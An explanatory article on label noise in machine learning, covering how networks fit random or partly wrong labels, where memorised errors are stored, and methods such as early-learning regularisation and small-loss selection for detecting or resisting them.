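# Can AI models tell true from false training data? Label noise, memorisation and learned beliefs

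## What a false label is and what it means to tell it apart

Some of the data that machine-learning models learn from is wrong. A photograph of a dog may be labelled "cat", or a web page may give the wrong year for a battle. Label noise is the standard term for wrong answers in a training set, whatever their cause. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), citing a 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues, puts it at roughly 5 per cent of labels in real-world datasets. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports a range from 8.0 to 38.5 per cent. The estimates presumably differ because they cover different datasets. For text, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists factual errors in large collections among the causes of false output from language models.

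A model trained on data that contains errors might discard the errors, memorise them one by one, or learn them as if they were true. Only experiments can show which happens, and understanding those experiments requires some knowledge of how training uses a label.

### How training uses a label

A training example pairs an input, such as a picture, with a label, the answer attached to it. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and for each input it outputs a probability for every possible label. Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded labels more probable, usually by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 2.30 for 0.1 and 6.9 for 0.001, so it is large when the model is confident in a different label.

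Nobody solves for the best parameters directly. The training program draws a small batch of examples, averages their losses, works out in which direction each parameter would have to move to lower that average, and moves all of them a little way. This is a gradient step. In the notation of Song and colleagues, lightly changed, it reads

$$\Theta_{t+1} = \Theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla\Big(\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{(x,\tilde y)\in B_t}\ell\big(f(x;\Theta_t),\tilde y\big)\Big),$$

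where $\Theta$ stands for the parameters, $B_t$ for the batch, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\ell$ for the loss. The tilde on $\tilde y$ marks a label that may be wrong. The correct label $y$ appears nowhere in the formula.

*Softmax Regression Implementation*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes training a model on 60,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes, with another 10,000 held back for checking. At the start the model gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so the loss begins near 2.30. With batches of 256 pictures, one full pass through the training data (an epoch) takes about 235 steps. After ten epochs the model's most probable label matches the recorded one on about 84 per cent of the training pictures (the training accuracy) and about 83 per cent of the held-back ones (the test accuracy, or validation accuracy when the held-back set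 also guides the design). The two accuracies are close because the model has only 7,850 parameters, too few to memorise 60,000 pictures. Memorising here means reproducing the label of one training example without a pattern that carries over to new examples. Large networks can fit any labels, even random ones, so their training accuracy alone is weak evidence that they have learned such a pattern.

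Language models fit the same description, although nobody labels their data by hand. The input is a stretch of text and the label is the next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or part of one). Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, call this self-supervision because the word order of the text supplies the labels. One of their examples is "The square root of 4 is", with the label "2". If a page in the training data has "3" there instead, the label is "3", and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives "3". In a false sentence, then, most of the labels are unobjectionable, since the grammar is fine, and one or two make the sentence false. Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, commonly uses the same loss.

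### Kinds of wrong label

Researchers usually classify label noise by what the chance of an error depends on. Under uniform (or symmetric) noise, all labels are equally likely to be wrong, and all wrong labels are equally likely to replace them. With $c$ classes and a noise rate $\tau$, a label stays the same with probability $1-\tau$ and changes to each of the other labels with probability $\tau/(c-1)$. With ten classes and 40 per cent noise, a picture of a dog keeps its label 60 per cent of the time and gets each of the other nine labels about 4.4 per cent of the time. Under class-dependent noise, some confusions are more likely than others; Song and colleagues give the example of annotators mistaking a dog for a cat more often than for a fish. In the extreme case, every mislabelled dog is labelled a cat. Under example-dependent noise, the chance of an error also varies from one picture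 to the next, so a blurred picture of a dog at dusk is more likely to be mislabelled than a well-lit one. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) uses the same three models and describes the class-dependent and example-dependent ones as more realistic.

Some terms for label noise vary between papers. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses "noisy not at random" for errors that depend on the features of the input. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses "noisy at random" for those errors and reserves "not at random" for errors that an adversary chooses.

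A cruder distinction, between random and systematic errors, is more useful for asking whether a model can tell true from false. A random error is one that nothing in the example predicts, such as an annotator's slip of the finger. A systematic error follows a pattern that a model could learn, as when an annotator thinks every husky is a wolf. Much real noise mixes the two. If 40 per cent of dogs are labelled as cats, no one can predict which dogs, but the tendency to label dogs as cats is itself a pattern.

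Uniform noise turns out to be fairly harmless in theory, and the reason takes only a few lines. Diochnos separates two quantities that are easy to run together. The true risk $R$ of a classification rule is the chance that it gets a fresh example wrong. Its disagreement rate is the chance that its output differs from the recorded label, which may itself be faulty. Take two classes and flip each label with probability $\eta$. Output and record differ when the label is intact and the rule is wrong, which has probability $(1-\eta)R$, or when the label is flipped and the rule is right, which has probability $\eta(1-R)$. The sum is

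$$\text{disagreement rate} = \eta + (1-2\eta)R.$$

At 30 per cent noise, a perfect rule disagrees with 30 per cent of the labels, and a rule that errs on one example in ten disagrees with 34 per cent. The perfect rule disagrees with fewer labels at every noise rate below one half, but noise narrows the gap between the two rules, here from ten points to four, so more data is needed to tell them apart. The number of examples in the guarantee that Diochnos proves grows with the noise rate $\eta$ as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, a factor of 6.25 at 30 per cent noise and 100 at 45 per cent. At 50 per cent the labels carry no information, and above that the perfect rule disagrees with more labels than the flawed one.

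The formula applies to new examples from the noisy source, not to the training set. A network that has memorised its training set can match every label in it and still classify new examples poorly. If the test set has the same kind of errors, a model that has learned them will seem more accurate than it is. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* warns that scores against noisy labels can substantially overstate accuracy on clean data.

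### Seven copies against three

Suppose a training set contains ten copies of one question. Seven carry answer A, which is correct, and three carry answer B. The input is identical each time, so the model has to give the same probabilities each time: $p$ to A and $1-p$ to B. (Probability on any third answer would only raise the loss.) The average cross-entropy loss over the ten copies is

$$L(p) = -0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p).$$

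The slope of the loss, $-0.7/p + 0.3/(1-p)$, is zero only at $p = 0.7$, and the curve rises on both sides, so this is the minimum. Gradient steps give the same result. Each copy with answer A pushes the network's raw score for A up by $1-p$, and each copy with answer B pushes it down by $p$. The pushes cancel when $7(1-p) = 3p$, which gives $p = 0.7$.

| Probability of A | Loss, seven A and three B | Loss, three A and seven B |
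|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.950 | 0.611 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.950 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 1.643 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 3.227 |

Near-certainty in the correct answer gives a higher loss than an even split, because the loss on the three wrong copies is so large. Still, a user who takes the model's most probable answer gets A every time, while one who samples from the probabilities gets B three times in ten. The most probable answer is 100 per cent right, although the data were only 70 per cent right, because most of the copies were correct and not because the model can spot errors.

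If the counts are reversed, with three copies for A and seven for B, the minimum moves to $p = 0.3$ and the top answer becomes B. The rest of the calculation stays the same, because the loss depends only on the model's probability and the recorded label, not on which answer is correct. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) similarly describes the training objective as having no built-in bias toward truth. B becomes the top answer only because the seven wrong copies agree with each other. If they had seven different wrong answers, the loss would be lowest when the model gave each of them 0.1, and A would still lead with 0.3. Random errors tend to be spread across different answers in this way, while systematic errors tend to repeat the same one.

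Real models roughly match the arithmetic. *Large Language Models*, lecture notes by Wiegmann, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2024), states the general rule that a model learns the distribution of the next word if it sees enough cases with the same preceding words and different next words. Kalai and colleagues offer a reason to expect this at scale. If we could lower the loss by multiplying the probabilities of some group of outputs by a constant and rescaling the rest to fit, then training has not reached a minimum, and further steps should remove the mismatch. They point to OpenAI's language model GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions tracked its success rate closely after pretraining and less closely after the later reinforcement learning.

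Correct labels need to be in the majority among similar examples, not just across the whole dataset. Diochnos retells a proof by Kearns and Li that shows why. Suppose 95 per cent of examples are of one common type, on which everyone agrees, and 5 per cent are of a rare type. An adversary who controls just under 4.8 per cent of the data, and uses all of it for rare examples with the wrong label, can make right and wrong labels for that type equal in number. No learning algorithm can then do better than guessing on the rare type, although more than 95 per cent of the whole dataset is correct. Something similar can happen without an adversary. For instance, labels produced by an earlier model may be wrong more than half the time on some types of example where that model is biased.

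Ten identical copies are a special case. Most questions in a real dataset appear once or in many wordings, so the network has to combine evidence from inputs that are similar but not identical. The inputs may also contain clues. If the three B copies all came from one website and the text named it, a model would get the lowest loss by answering B after that name and A everywhere else, which would perfectly separate the wrong copies from the right ones by their source. So a model may be able to sort true from false even though the loss has no term for truth, but any sorting has to come from some regularity in the data or from the way networks learn.

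### Four meanings of "telling true from false"

One meaning concerns timing: the model learns the false items later than the true ones. To measure it, experimenters plant errors whose positions they know, then record after each epoch on what fraction of the correctly labelled and of the mislabelled examples the model outputs the recorded label. If the second curve lags, the model has treated the two groups differently, even if both end at 100 per cent. A companion measure asks how a label got in. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, give Feldman's definition, which compares models trained with and without a given example:

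$$\text{mem} = \Pr[\text{recorded label} \mid \text{example in the training set}] - \Pr[\text{recorded label} \mid \text{example left out}].$$

A dog with the random label "ship" might score 0.94 (0.95 minus 0.01), which clearly indicates memorisation. A husky labelled "wolf" in a dataset that labels every husky that way would score close to zero, because the model would learn the same error from the other huskies. A low score therefore doesn't show that the label is right.

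Another meaning is that false items get less weight in the model's predictions. The natural measure is the share of probability on the correct answer,

$$s = \frac{q_0}{q_0 + q_1 + \dots + q_N},$$

where $q_0$ is the model's probability for the correct answer and $q_1$ to $q_N$ are its probabilities for the $N$ possible wrong ones. The comparison has to be with the share in the data. In the seven-to-three case a model that discounts errors would put A above 0.7. Krestnikov shows why the sum in the denominator matters. If half the records are right and the wrong half splits evenly among five different answers, a model that copies frequencies gives 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.1 to each wrong one. The correct answer then wins every head-to-head comparison although the model has discounted nothing. Accuracy of the top answer on clean test questions is a looser measure of the same thing, and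 often the one that users care about.

A model could also represent true and false items differently inside, whatever it outputs. Experimenters look for this difference with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as truth from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They fit the probe on some statements and test it on others, preferably on a different topic. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examines how training could make truth readable in this way. But a measure meant to detect truth may detect plausibility instead. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested for this with examples in the prompt rather than a probe. The examples were obvious cases, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, and the test items were common misconceptions and surprising truths, such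 as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. As pretraining went on, models switched back and forth between sorting by truth and sorting by plausibility, with no steady progress toward truth. A probe fitted and tested only on obvious cases could likewise be detecting plausibility.

Finally, a model may or may not act on a false item in its training data. Suppose fine-tuning texts wrongly say that a certain bridge has closed. Asking the model directly about the bridge mostly tests whether it recalls the texts. A better test is a task where the claim matters but isn't mentioned, such as planning a delivery route across the river, and comparing the result with that of an otherwise identical model that never saw the texts. If the false claim shapes answers across many such questions and tasks, we can reasonably call it a belief, meaning a claim the model treats as true, without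 taking a view on whether the model has a mind. A model may also say that the bridge has closed and still plan a route over it, or say that it is open and plan a detour.

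## Image classifiers trained on random labels

In the most extreme form of label noise, the labels are unrelated to the pictures. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) created this situation in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using two standard collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, plus 10,000 for testing. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. The researchers gave each training picture a random label that stayed the same throughout training, and trained standard networks on these labels. They did not change the hyperparameters, which are the settings a person chooses before training starts, such as the step size.

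One might expect training to stall, since there is nothing to learn. Instead the networks fitted the CIFAR-10 labels almost perfectly.

| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
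| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. With ten classes, blind guessing achieves a test accuracy of 10 per cent. With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling but then fell quickly, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network matched 95.20 per cent of the random labels, with a test accuracy of 0.11 per cent. The networks could also fit labels attached to random noise instead of photographs, and they began to converge sooner on noise than on photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images are easier to give different labels because they differ more from one another than two photographs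 of dogs do.

One label in ten was correct by accident, but nothing in the data favoured the correct class over the others. The networks therefore had no way to identify the false labels, and their chance-level test accuracy shouldn't be read as a failure to do so.

The result changes if the labels are always wrong rather than random. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a plain network on pictures of handwritten digits, each labelled with one of the nine incorrect digits. Test accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, far below chance. A picture of a 7 never had the label "7", and the network evidently applied this pattern to new pictures. Its outputs therefore carried information about the true digit.

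### Room for any set of labels

The random-label result was awkward for the theory of the time. Many explanations of why models do well on new examples relied on limited capacity: if a family of models is too restricted to fit arbitrary labels, then a good fit must reflect a real pattern. One standard measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is almost a description of the experiment. For two classes coded as $+1$ and $-1$, it is

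$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_{\sigma}\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\Big],$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are random signs and $h$ ranges over all the models in the family $\mathcal H$. If some model matches every set of random signs, the value is 1, the maximum, and the guarantee about new examples becomes empty. The networks that fitted random labels seem to be at or near that maximum, yet with true labels the same networks generalise well.

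Zhang and colleagues also proved that even a very simple network has this capacity. For any $n$ distinct points described by $d$ numbers each, a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can produce any chosen outputs. It computes

$$c(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\max\big(\langle a,x\rangle-b_j,\,0\big).$$

The $d$ weights in $a$ turn each picture into a single number, and we choose them so that no two pictures get the same number. We then sort the pictures by number and place one of the $n$ thresholds $b_j$ just below each picture's number. The picture with the lowest number activates only the first unit, so we can choose $w_1$ to give it the right output. The next picture activates the first two units, so we choose $w_2$ to make up the remaining difference, and we set the other weights the same way, in order.

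For example, suppose three pictures have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the outputs we want are 1, 0 and 1. The first picture requires $0.5w_1=1$, so $w_1=2$. The second requires $1.5\cdot 2+0.5w_2=0$, so $w_2=-6$. The third requires $2.5\cdot 2+1.5\cdot(-6)+0.5w_3=1$, so $w_3=10$. The same procedure works for any other three outputs, whether or not they are the correct labels.

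For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour channels, the construction needs 102,352 weights, and the small Inception network has about sixteen times as many. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, while the experiments showed that ordinary gradient steps can find a fit.

Random labels for 50,000 images, chosen from ten classes, contain about 166,000 bits of information, or 0.1 bits for each of Inception's parameters. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured a capacity of about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter in language models. The architectures differ, so the comparison is rough, but 0.1 bits per parameter appears to be well within Inception's capacity.

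### Why regularisation did not stop it

Regularisation techniques discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Zhang and colleagues tried three. Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights. Dropout switches off random units at each step, so the network can't rely on any one of them. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of each picture, for instance cropped, flipped or slightly rotated ones.

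With weight decay at its default strength, Inception and the three-layer network still fitted 100 per cent of the random CIFAR-10 labels, and the one-layer network fitted 99.21 per cent. With augmentation, Inception reached 99.28 per cent after more epochs and a change to one decay setting. The researchers used dropout only on ImageNet, where a network with both dropout and weight decay fitted 91.18 per cent of the random labels.

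A plausible reason is that these techniques make memorising harder but don't give the network another way to lower its loss. On random CIFAR-10 labels, a network that memorises nothing can't get its average loss below about 2.30, the loss for a uniform guess, while one that memorises everything can get close to zero. The penalty for larger weights was evidently too small to cancel that reduction. Augmentation doesn't cancel it either, because every altered copy of a picture keeps the same random label.

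AlexNet was an exception. With weight decay, it failed to converge on random labels but reached 100 per cent training accuracy and 77.36 per cent test accuracy on true labels. In this one case, the penalty prevented the network from fitting random labels but not true ones. The paper gives no explanation. Presumably a strong enough penalty would block memorisation in the other networks too, but the default settings didn't. The networks also don't need regularisation to generalise. On true labels, Inception scored 89.05 per cent on the test set with cropping and weight decay and 85.75 per cent with neither.

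### What the network learns from random labels

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found that a network with perfect accuracy on random labels behaves partly like a lookup table. They trained 20 convolutional networks on the same random CIFAR-10 labels, each from different random starting weights. The networks came to agree on the training pictures, but on new pictures they disagreed more and more while each became more confident. With true labels, disagreement stayed low. The networks therefore did not learn any shared rule from the random labels.

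The networks needed to see each picture fewer times to memorise its label when the training set was larger. The curve that Attri and Guth fitted implies about 59 passes to reach 95 per cent training accuracy with 3,125 pictures, and about 36 with all 50,000. The networks therefore didn't store each label independently, since the number of passes would then not have depended on the number of pictures. The cause of the effect is unknown, but shared features of natural images can't fully explain it, because it also appeared with random pixels.

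In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) asked whether what a network learns from random labels is useful later. In one experiment they trained VGG16, a deep convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then on 25,000 different pictures with either real or random labels. Between the two rounds they rescaled the weights to their original overall size, because larger weights alone can change training speed. The second round was faster than training from scratch in one configuration and slower in another.

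The speed-up comes from the pictures rather than the labels. A filter in the first layer processes a small patch, perhaps three pixels by three, and some patterns of variation across patches are much more common than others. The covariance matrix of the patches records how their pixels vary together, and the trained filter weights have a covariance matrix too. Maennel and colleagues proved, for Gaussian inputs, that training on random labels aligns the two matrices, so that the main directions of variation in the data are also main directions of variation in the weights. The proof relies on symmetry. The random starting weights and random labels have no preferred direction, so any preferred direction in the trained weights must come from the inputs. Measurements on real photographs showed nearly the same alignment.

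To check that this alignment explains the speed-up, the researchers replaced the trained filters of a small network with random ones that had the same covariance. The new filters can't contain any memorised label, yet they gave almost the full benefit. The researchers then built starting filters for three layers directly from the statistics of the pictures, without using random labels. After 100 steps on real labels, test accuracy was 40 per cent, compared with 31 per cent from an ordinary start. After 1,000 steps, it was 56 per cent, compared with 53 per cent.

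The slowdown comes from the later layers. The units in these networks output zero whenever their input is negative. In the harmful configuration, many late units became so specialised in the first round of training that they output zero for nearly all pictures as soon as the task changed. A unit that outputs zero also passes back no gradient, so it can stay inactive, leaving the network with fewer working units for the new task. Making the layers wider reduced the harm because more units remained active. Maennel and colleagues found across many experiments that random labels very often sped up later training and rarely slowed it. The benefit is limited to speed, though. In both VGG16 examples, final test accuracy on real labels was lower than after training from scratch, which they note but don't investigate.

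*The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result for handwritten digits. A classifier built on features learned from random labels was less accurate than one built on features from an untrained network with random weights. The two findings may be compatible, because these networks had only one hidden layer, so the same layer that could pick up image statistics also had to encode the random labels.

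### Where the wrong labels are stored

*On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) found evidence that networks trained on partly shuffled labels memorise the wrong labels in their late layers. Early layers still grouped pictures by their true class, even pictures with a false label, and grouping by false label appeared abruptly in the late layers. Resetting only the last convolutional layer of VGG16 to its weights from an earlier point in training restored more than 90 per cent of the network's peak test accuracy. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2025) likewise found that networks trained on shuffled labels keep information in their layers that would allow much better classification by the true labels.

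*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) reports instead that memorisation depends on a small number of units scattered across the layers. The researchers gave 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training pictures a wrong label and let a network memorise them. Then they erased one layer, froze the rest, and retrained the erased layer on correctly labelled pictures only. For most layers, including the last few, the network still produced nearly all the wrong labels, so the information must have been in the other layers. Switching off about 5 filter channels was enough to change the output for a mislabelled picture, compared with about 16 for a correctly labelled one.

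They also trained a network with a few units reserved for each picture. Switching off all the reserved units cut accuracy on the wrong labels from 99.3 to 3.1 per cent and raised test accuracy from 79.3 to 82.7 per cent. Accuracy on correctly labelled training pictures fell from 99.9 to 90.8 per cent, and many of the pictures the network now got wrong were odd or ambiguous ones that it had also had to memorise. The critical layers differed between networks and tasks, which may explain some of the conflict with Stephenson and colleagues' results. Both results are consistent with early layers remaining useful for the true classes, but the false labels are not stored only in the last layer.

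*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares three kinds of error in the data used to fine-tune three language models: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion). The tasks were judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. The researchers either replaced the answer with a wrong one, put typing errors into about a tenth of the input's words, or added grammatical errors to the input. They used error rates of 20, 30 and 40 per cent and tested every model on clean data.

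| Task (measure) | Model | Clean data | 20% wrong answers | 30% wrong answers | 40% wrong answers | 40% typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (accuracy) | GPT-2 | 91.33 | 90.72 | 88.82 | 75.51 | 90.91 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.41 | 90.71 | 81.62 | 57.72 | 94.21 |
| | Llama-2 | 94.12 | 91.62 | 95.12 | 85.13 | 94.11 |
| Questions (F1, word overlap) | GPT-2 | 35.51 | 33.68 | 32.64 | 31.58 | 43.97 |
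| | Qwen2 | 68.00 | 60.91 | 51.9 | 49.72 | 69.62 |
| | Llama-2 | 85.72 | 79.00 | 52.2 | 73.93 | 83.71 |
| Translation (BLEU, phrase overlap) | GPT-2 | 5.08 | 3.79 | 2.47 | 1.84 | 4.79 |
| | Qwen2 | 44.80 | 43.52 | 42.44 | 42.68 | 44.48 |
| | Llama-2 | 51.95 | 51.86 | 49.95 | 50.37 | 52.04 |

Wrong answers lowered scores the most, while grammatical errors never changed a score by more than three points. The design partly explains this, because a few typing errors leave the correct answer in place, while a wrong answer removes it. Some of the numbers are erratic. Llama-2 scores higher on reviews with 30 per cent wrong answers than with none, and its score on questions drops to 52.2 at 30 per cent, then rises to 73.93 at 40. The overall ranking is fairly reliable, but small differences between cells probably mean little.

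To locate the damage, the researchers compared the internal activations of each noisy model and its clean counterpart, layer by layer. The early layers stayed very similar in most cases. The differences were largest in the later layers, where probes could recover the most information about the task. Attention, which weighs the words of the input, changed little.

However, a change in a late layer's activations can originate in an earlier layer's weights. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested the weights directly by fine-tuning four small language models on 12 classification tasks with 15 per cent wrong labels, then swapping in layers from models trained on the original labels. Swapping a single layer rarely removed much of the memorisation. In the two tasks they describe in detail, removing all of it required swapping 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. Early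 layers generally mattered more than late ones across tasks, though later layers became more important on tasks where the model generalised better. The activations for a mislabelled text drifted gradually from its true class toward its false one, layer by layer, so memorisation that starts in early layers may be most visible in late ones.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) found that recalling a memorised error can depend on correct computation. Its language models learned four-digit addition from data with some wrong sums. When the models reproduced a memorised wrong sum, they still computed the intermediate results of the addition internally, and disrupting that computation disrupted their recall of the wrong sum.

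## Image classifiers trained on partly wrong labels

A network trained on random labels can do little except memorise them. In most real training sets, though, the majority of labels are correct and follow patterns, while a minority are wrong. A large network can usually fit both. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) concluded in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks learn patterns shared by many examples first and memorise the exceptions later.

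### Patterns before exceptions

Arpit and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to compare ordinary data with two kinds of noise: real pictures with random labels, and random pixels in place of pictures. In one experiment they trained a network 100 times for one epoch, with new starting weights and a new order of examples each time, and counted how often it got each of 1,000 examples wrong. A network that stored examples one by one should find them all about equally hard. With real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random pixels, error rates varied between examples no more than they would by chance. With random labels, the variation was in between, so the network probably used some shared patterns even there.

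The researchers also measured how much each training example affected the later course of training. If $\mathcal L_t$ is the average loss after $t$ steps and $x$ is an example from earlier in training, its loss sensitivity at step $t$ is

$$g_x^t=\left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal L_t}{\partial x}\right\rVert_1 ,$$

the summed effect on the loss of small changes to the example's pixels. In a small network trained on 1,000 shrunken digits, only some of the real examples had a high average sensitivity, while nearly all of the random ones did. Presumably one ordinary 7 matters little when a hundred others teach the same pattern, whereas no other example can replace one that the network has to memorise.

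The critical sample ratio estimates how complicated a network's decision boundaries are. It is the fraction of pictures for which a tiny change, at most 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255, can change the network's top answer. Arpit and colleagues randomised between 20 and 80 per cent of the training labels and tracked the ratio through training. Accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the ratio rose sharply. The network had first learned fairly simple boundaries that worked on new pictures, then made them more complicated to fit individual wrong labels.

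Regularisation at default strength didn't prevent networks from fitting random labels, but Arpit and colleagues found that stronger settings can. They tested several techniques at different strengths, training a separate network for each setting, and compared its accuracy on random labels with the accuracy it could reach on real ones. Dropout was the best at limiting memorisation with little loss of accuracy on real data, especially when combined with adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to fool the network.

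Arpit and colleagues also found that networks need more epochs to fit a larger training set, and that noise makes the increase steeper, but Attri and Guth later found that networks memorise random labels in fewer epochs when there are more of them. The experiments used different architectures, and Arpit and colleagues counted epochs to 100 per cent training accuracy rather than 95, so a few hard-to-fit examples could explain some of the conflict.

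### What happens to a mislabelled picture

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) flipped 40 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random and trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network. For each mislabelled picture, they tracked whether the network's top answer was the true class, the wrong label the picture had been given or another class.

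Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled pictures, so its answers were more accurate than the labels it was learning from. For example, it classified a dog labelled "ship" as "dog". It eventually memorised the wrong labels and classified the same picture as "ship".

The gradients explain both stages. As with the ten copies of one question, each example pushes its recorded label's score up by one minus the probability the model gives that label, and pushes every other label's score down by the probability the model gives that other label.

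Suppose that 60 of 100 dog pictures are labelled "dog" and the other 40 have labels spread evenly over the other nine classes. At the start of training, the classifier gives every class a probability of about 0.1. The correctly labelled pictures push the "dog" score up by $60\times0.9=54$, and the mislabelled ones push it down by only $40\times0.1=4$. No other class's score rises overall, because only four or five pictures push it up and about 96 push it down. The classifier therefore learns to treat the features that dogs share as evidence for "dog", including in the mislabelled pictures.

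The balance changes as the network improves. Once it gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for all these pictures, the correctly labelled ones push the score up by only $60\times0.1=6$, while the mislabelled ones push it down by $40\times0.9=36$. If the pictures were identical, the pushes would cancel at a probability of 0.6. But each picture has details that no other picture has, and the network can use them to lower its loss further. It learns to treat the details of one dog mislabelled "ship" as evidence for "ship", with little effect on its predictions for other dogs.

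Liu and colleagues proved that the same two stages occur in a much simpler model, a linear classifier with two classes. One class's examples scatter around a point $v$ and the other's around $-v$, in a space with nearly as many dimensions as there are examples. At first, all examples have similar weight in the gradient and most labels are correct, so the gradient points roughly along $v$, the direction that separates the classes. As the classifier improves, the correctly labelled examples lose weight and the mislabelled ones gain it. The gradient then turns towards directions unrelated to $v$, and there are enough of these for the classifier to fit every wrong label. Early learning depends on most labels being correct, which holds in the proof because each randomised label has an even chance of being right.

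### Holding on to what the network learned early

If the network's early answers are better than its labels, training could use them to counteract the labels. Liu and colleagues did this with a method they call early-learning regularisation. For each picture $i$, the training program keeps a target $t^{(i)}$, a running average of the probabilities that the network has given so far:

$$t^{(i)}\leftarrow \beta\, t^{(i)}+(1-\beta)\,p^{(i)} .$$

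It then adds a term to the cross-entropy loss:

$$L_{\text{ELR}}=L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\!\big(1-\langle p^{(i)},t^{(i)}\rangle\big).$$

The inner product $\langle p,t\rangle$ is large when the network's current answer agrees with its earlier answers. The logarithm falls as agreement rises, so the term rewards the network for keeping its earlier answers, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

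For example, suppose the network gives a dog picture probabilities of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "ship", and the picture's target is 0.9 and 0.1. With $\lambda=1$, the extra term pushes the "dog" score up by 0.49. If the recorded label is "ship", cross-entropy pushes the "dog" score down by 0.8, and the extra term reduces this to 0.31. If the label is "dog", cross-entropy pushes the score up by only 0.2, and the extra term raises this to 0.69. The regularisation thus weakens the influence of wrong labels and keeps correctly labelled pictures influential after the network has learned them.

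The test accuracies for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 show a large benefit, especially when most labels are noisy.

| Label noise | Cross-entropy alone | With early-learning regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20% | 86.98% | 91.16% |
| Uniform, 40% | 81.88% | 89.15% |
| Uniform, 60% | 74.14% | 86.12% |
| Uniform, 80% | 53.82% | 73.86% |
| Class-dependent, 40% | 80.11% | 90.12% |

On Clothing1M, a million pictures from shopping websites with labels taken from the surrounding text, accuracy rose less, from 69.10 to 72.87 per cent. The method has no outside source of correct labels and preserves whatever the network learns early, so it should help less when the network also learns the errors early.

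### Using the order to find errors

Many methods for detecting label errors use the same delay. The simplest, small-loss selection, trains a network for a while and treats examples with a low loss as correctly labelled. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) describes several variants. Co-teaching trains two networks, and each picks low-loss examples for the other to learn from. DivideMix fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses, one for correctly labelled pictures and one for mislabelled ones, and trains on the pictures in the high-loss group without their labels.

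Another option is to stop training before memorisation begins. This requires detecting when accuracy on new examples has peaked, and a held-out set with random label errors is often good enough. Random errors lower the scores of all models but preserve their ranking, as the formula for the disagreement rate implies. Zhu (2025), in *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing*, used such a set to stop fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, near its peak accuracy. More complicated methods for handling noise rarely raised peak accuracy much.

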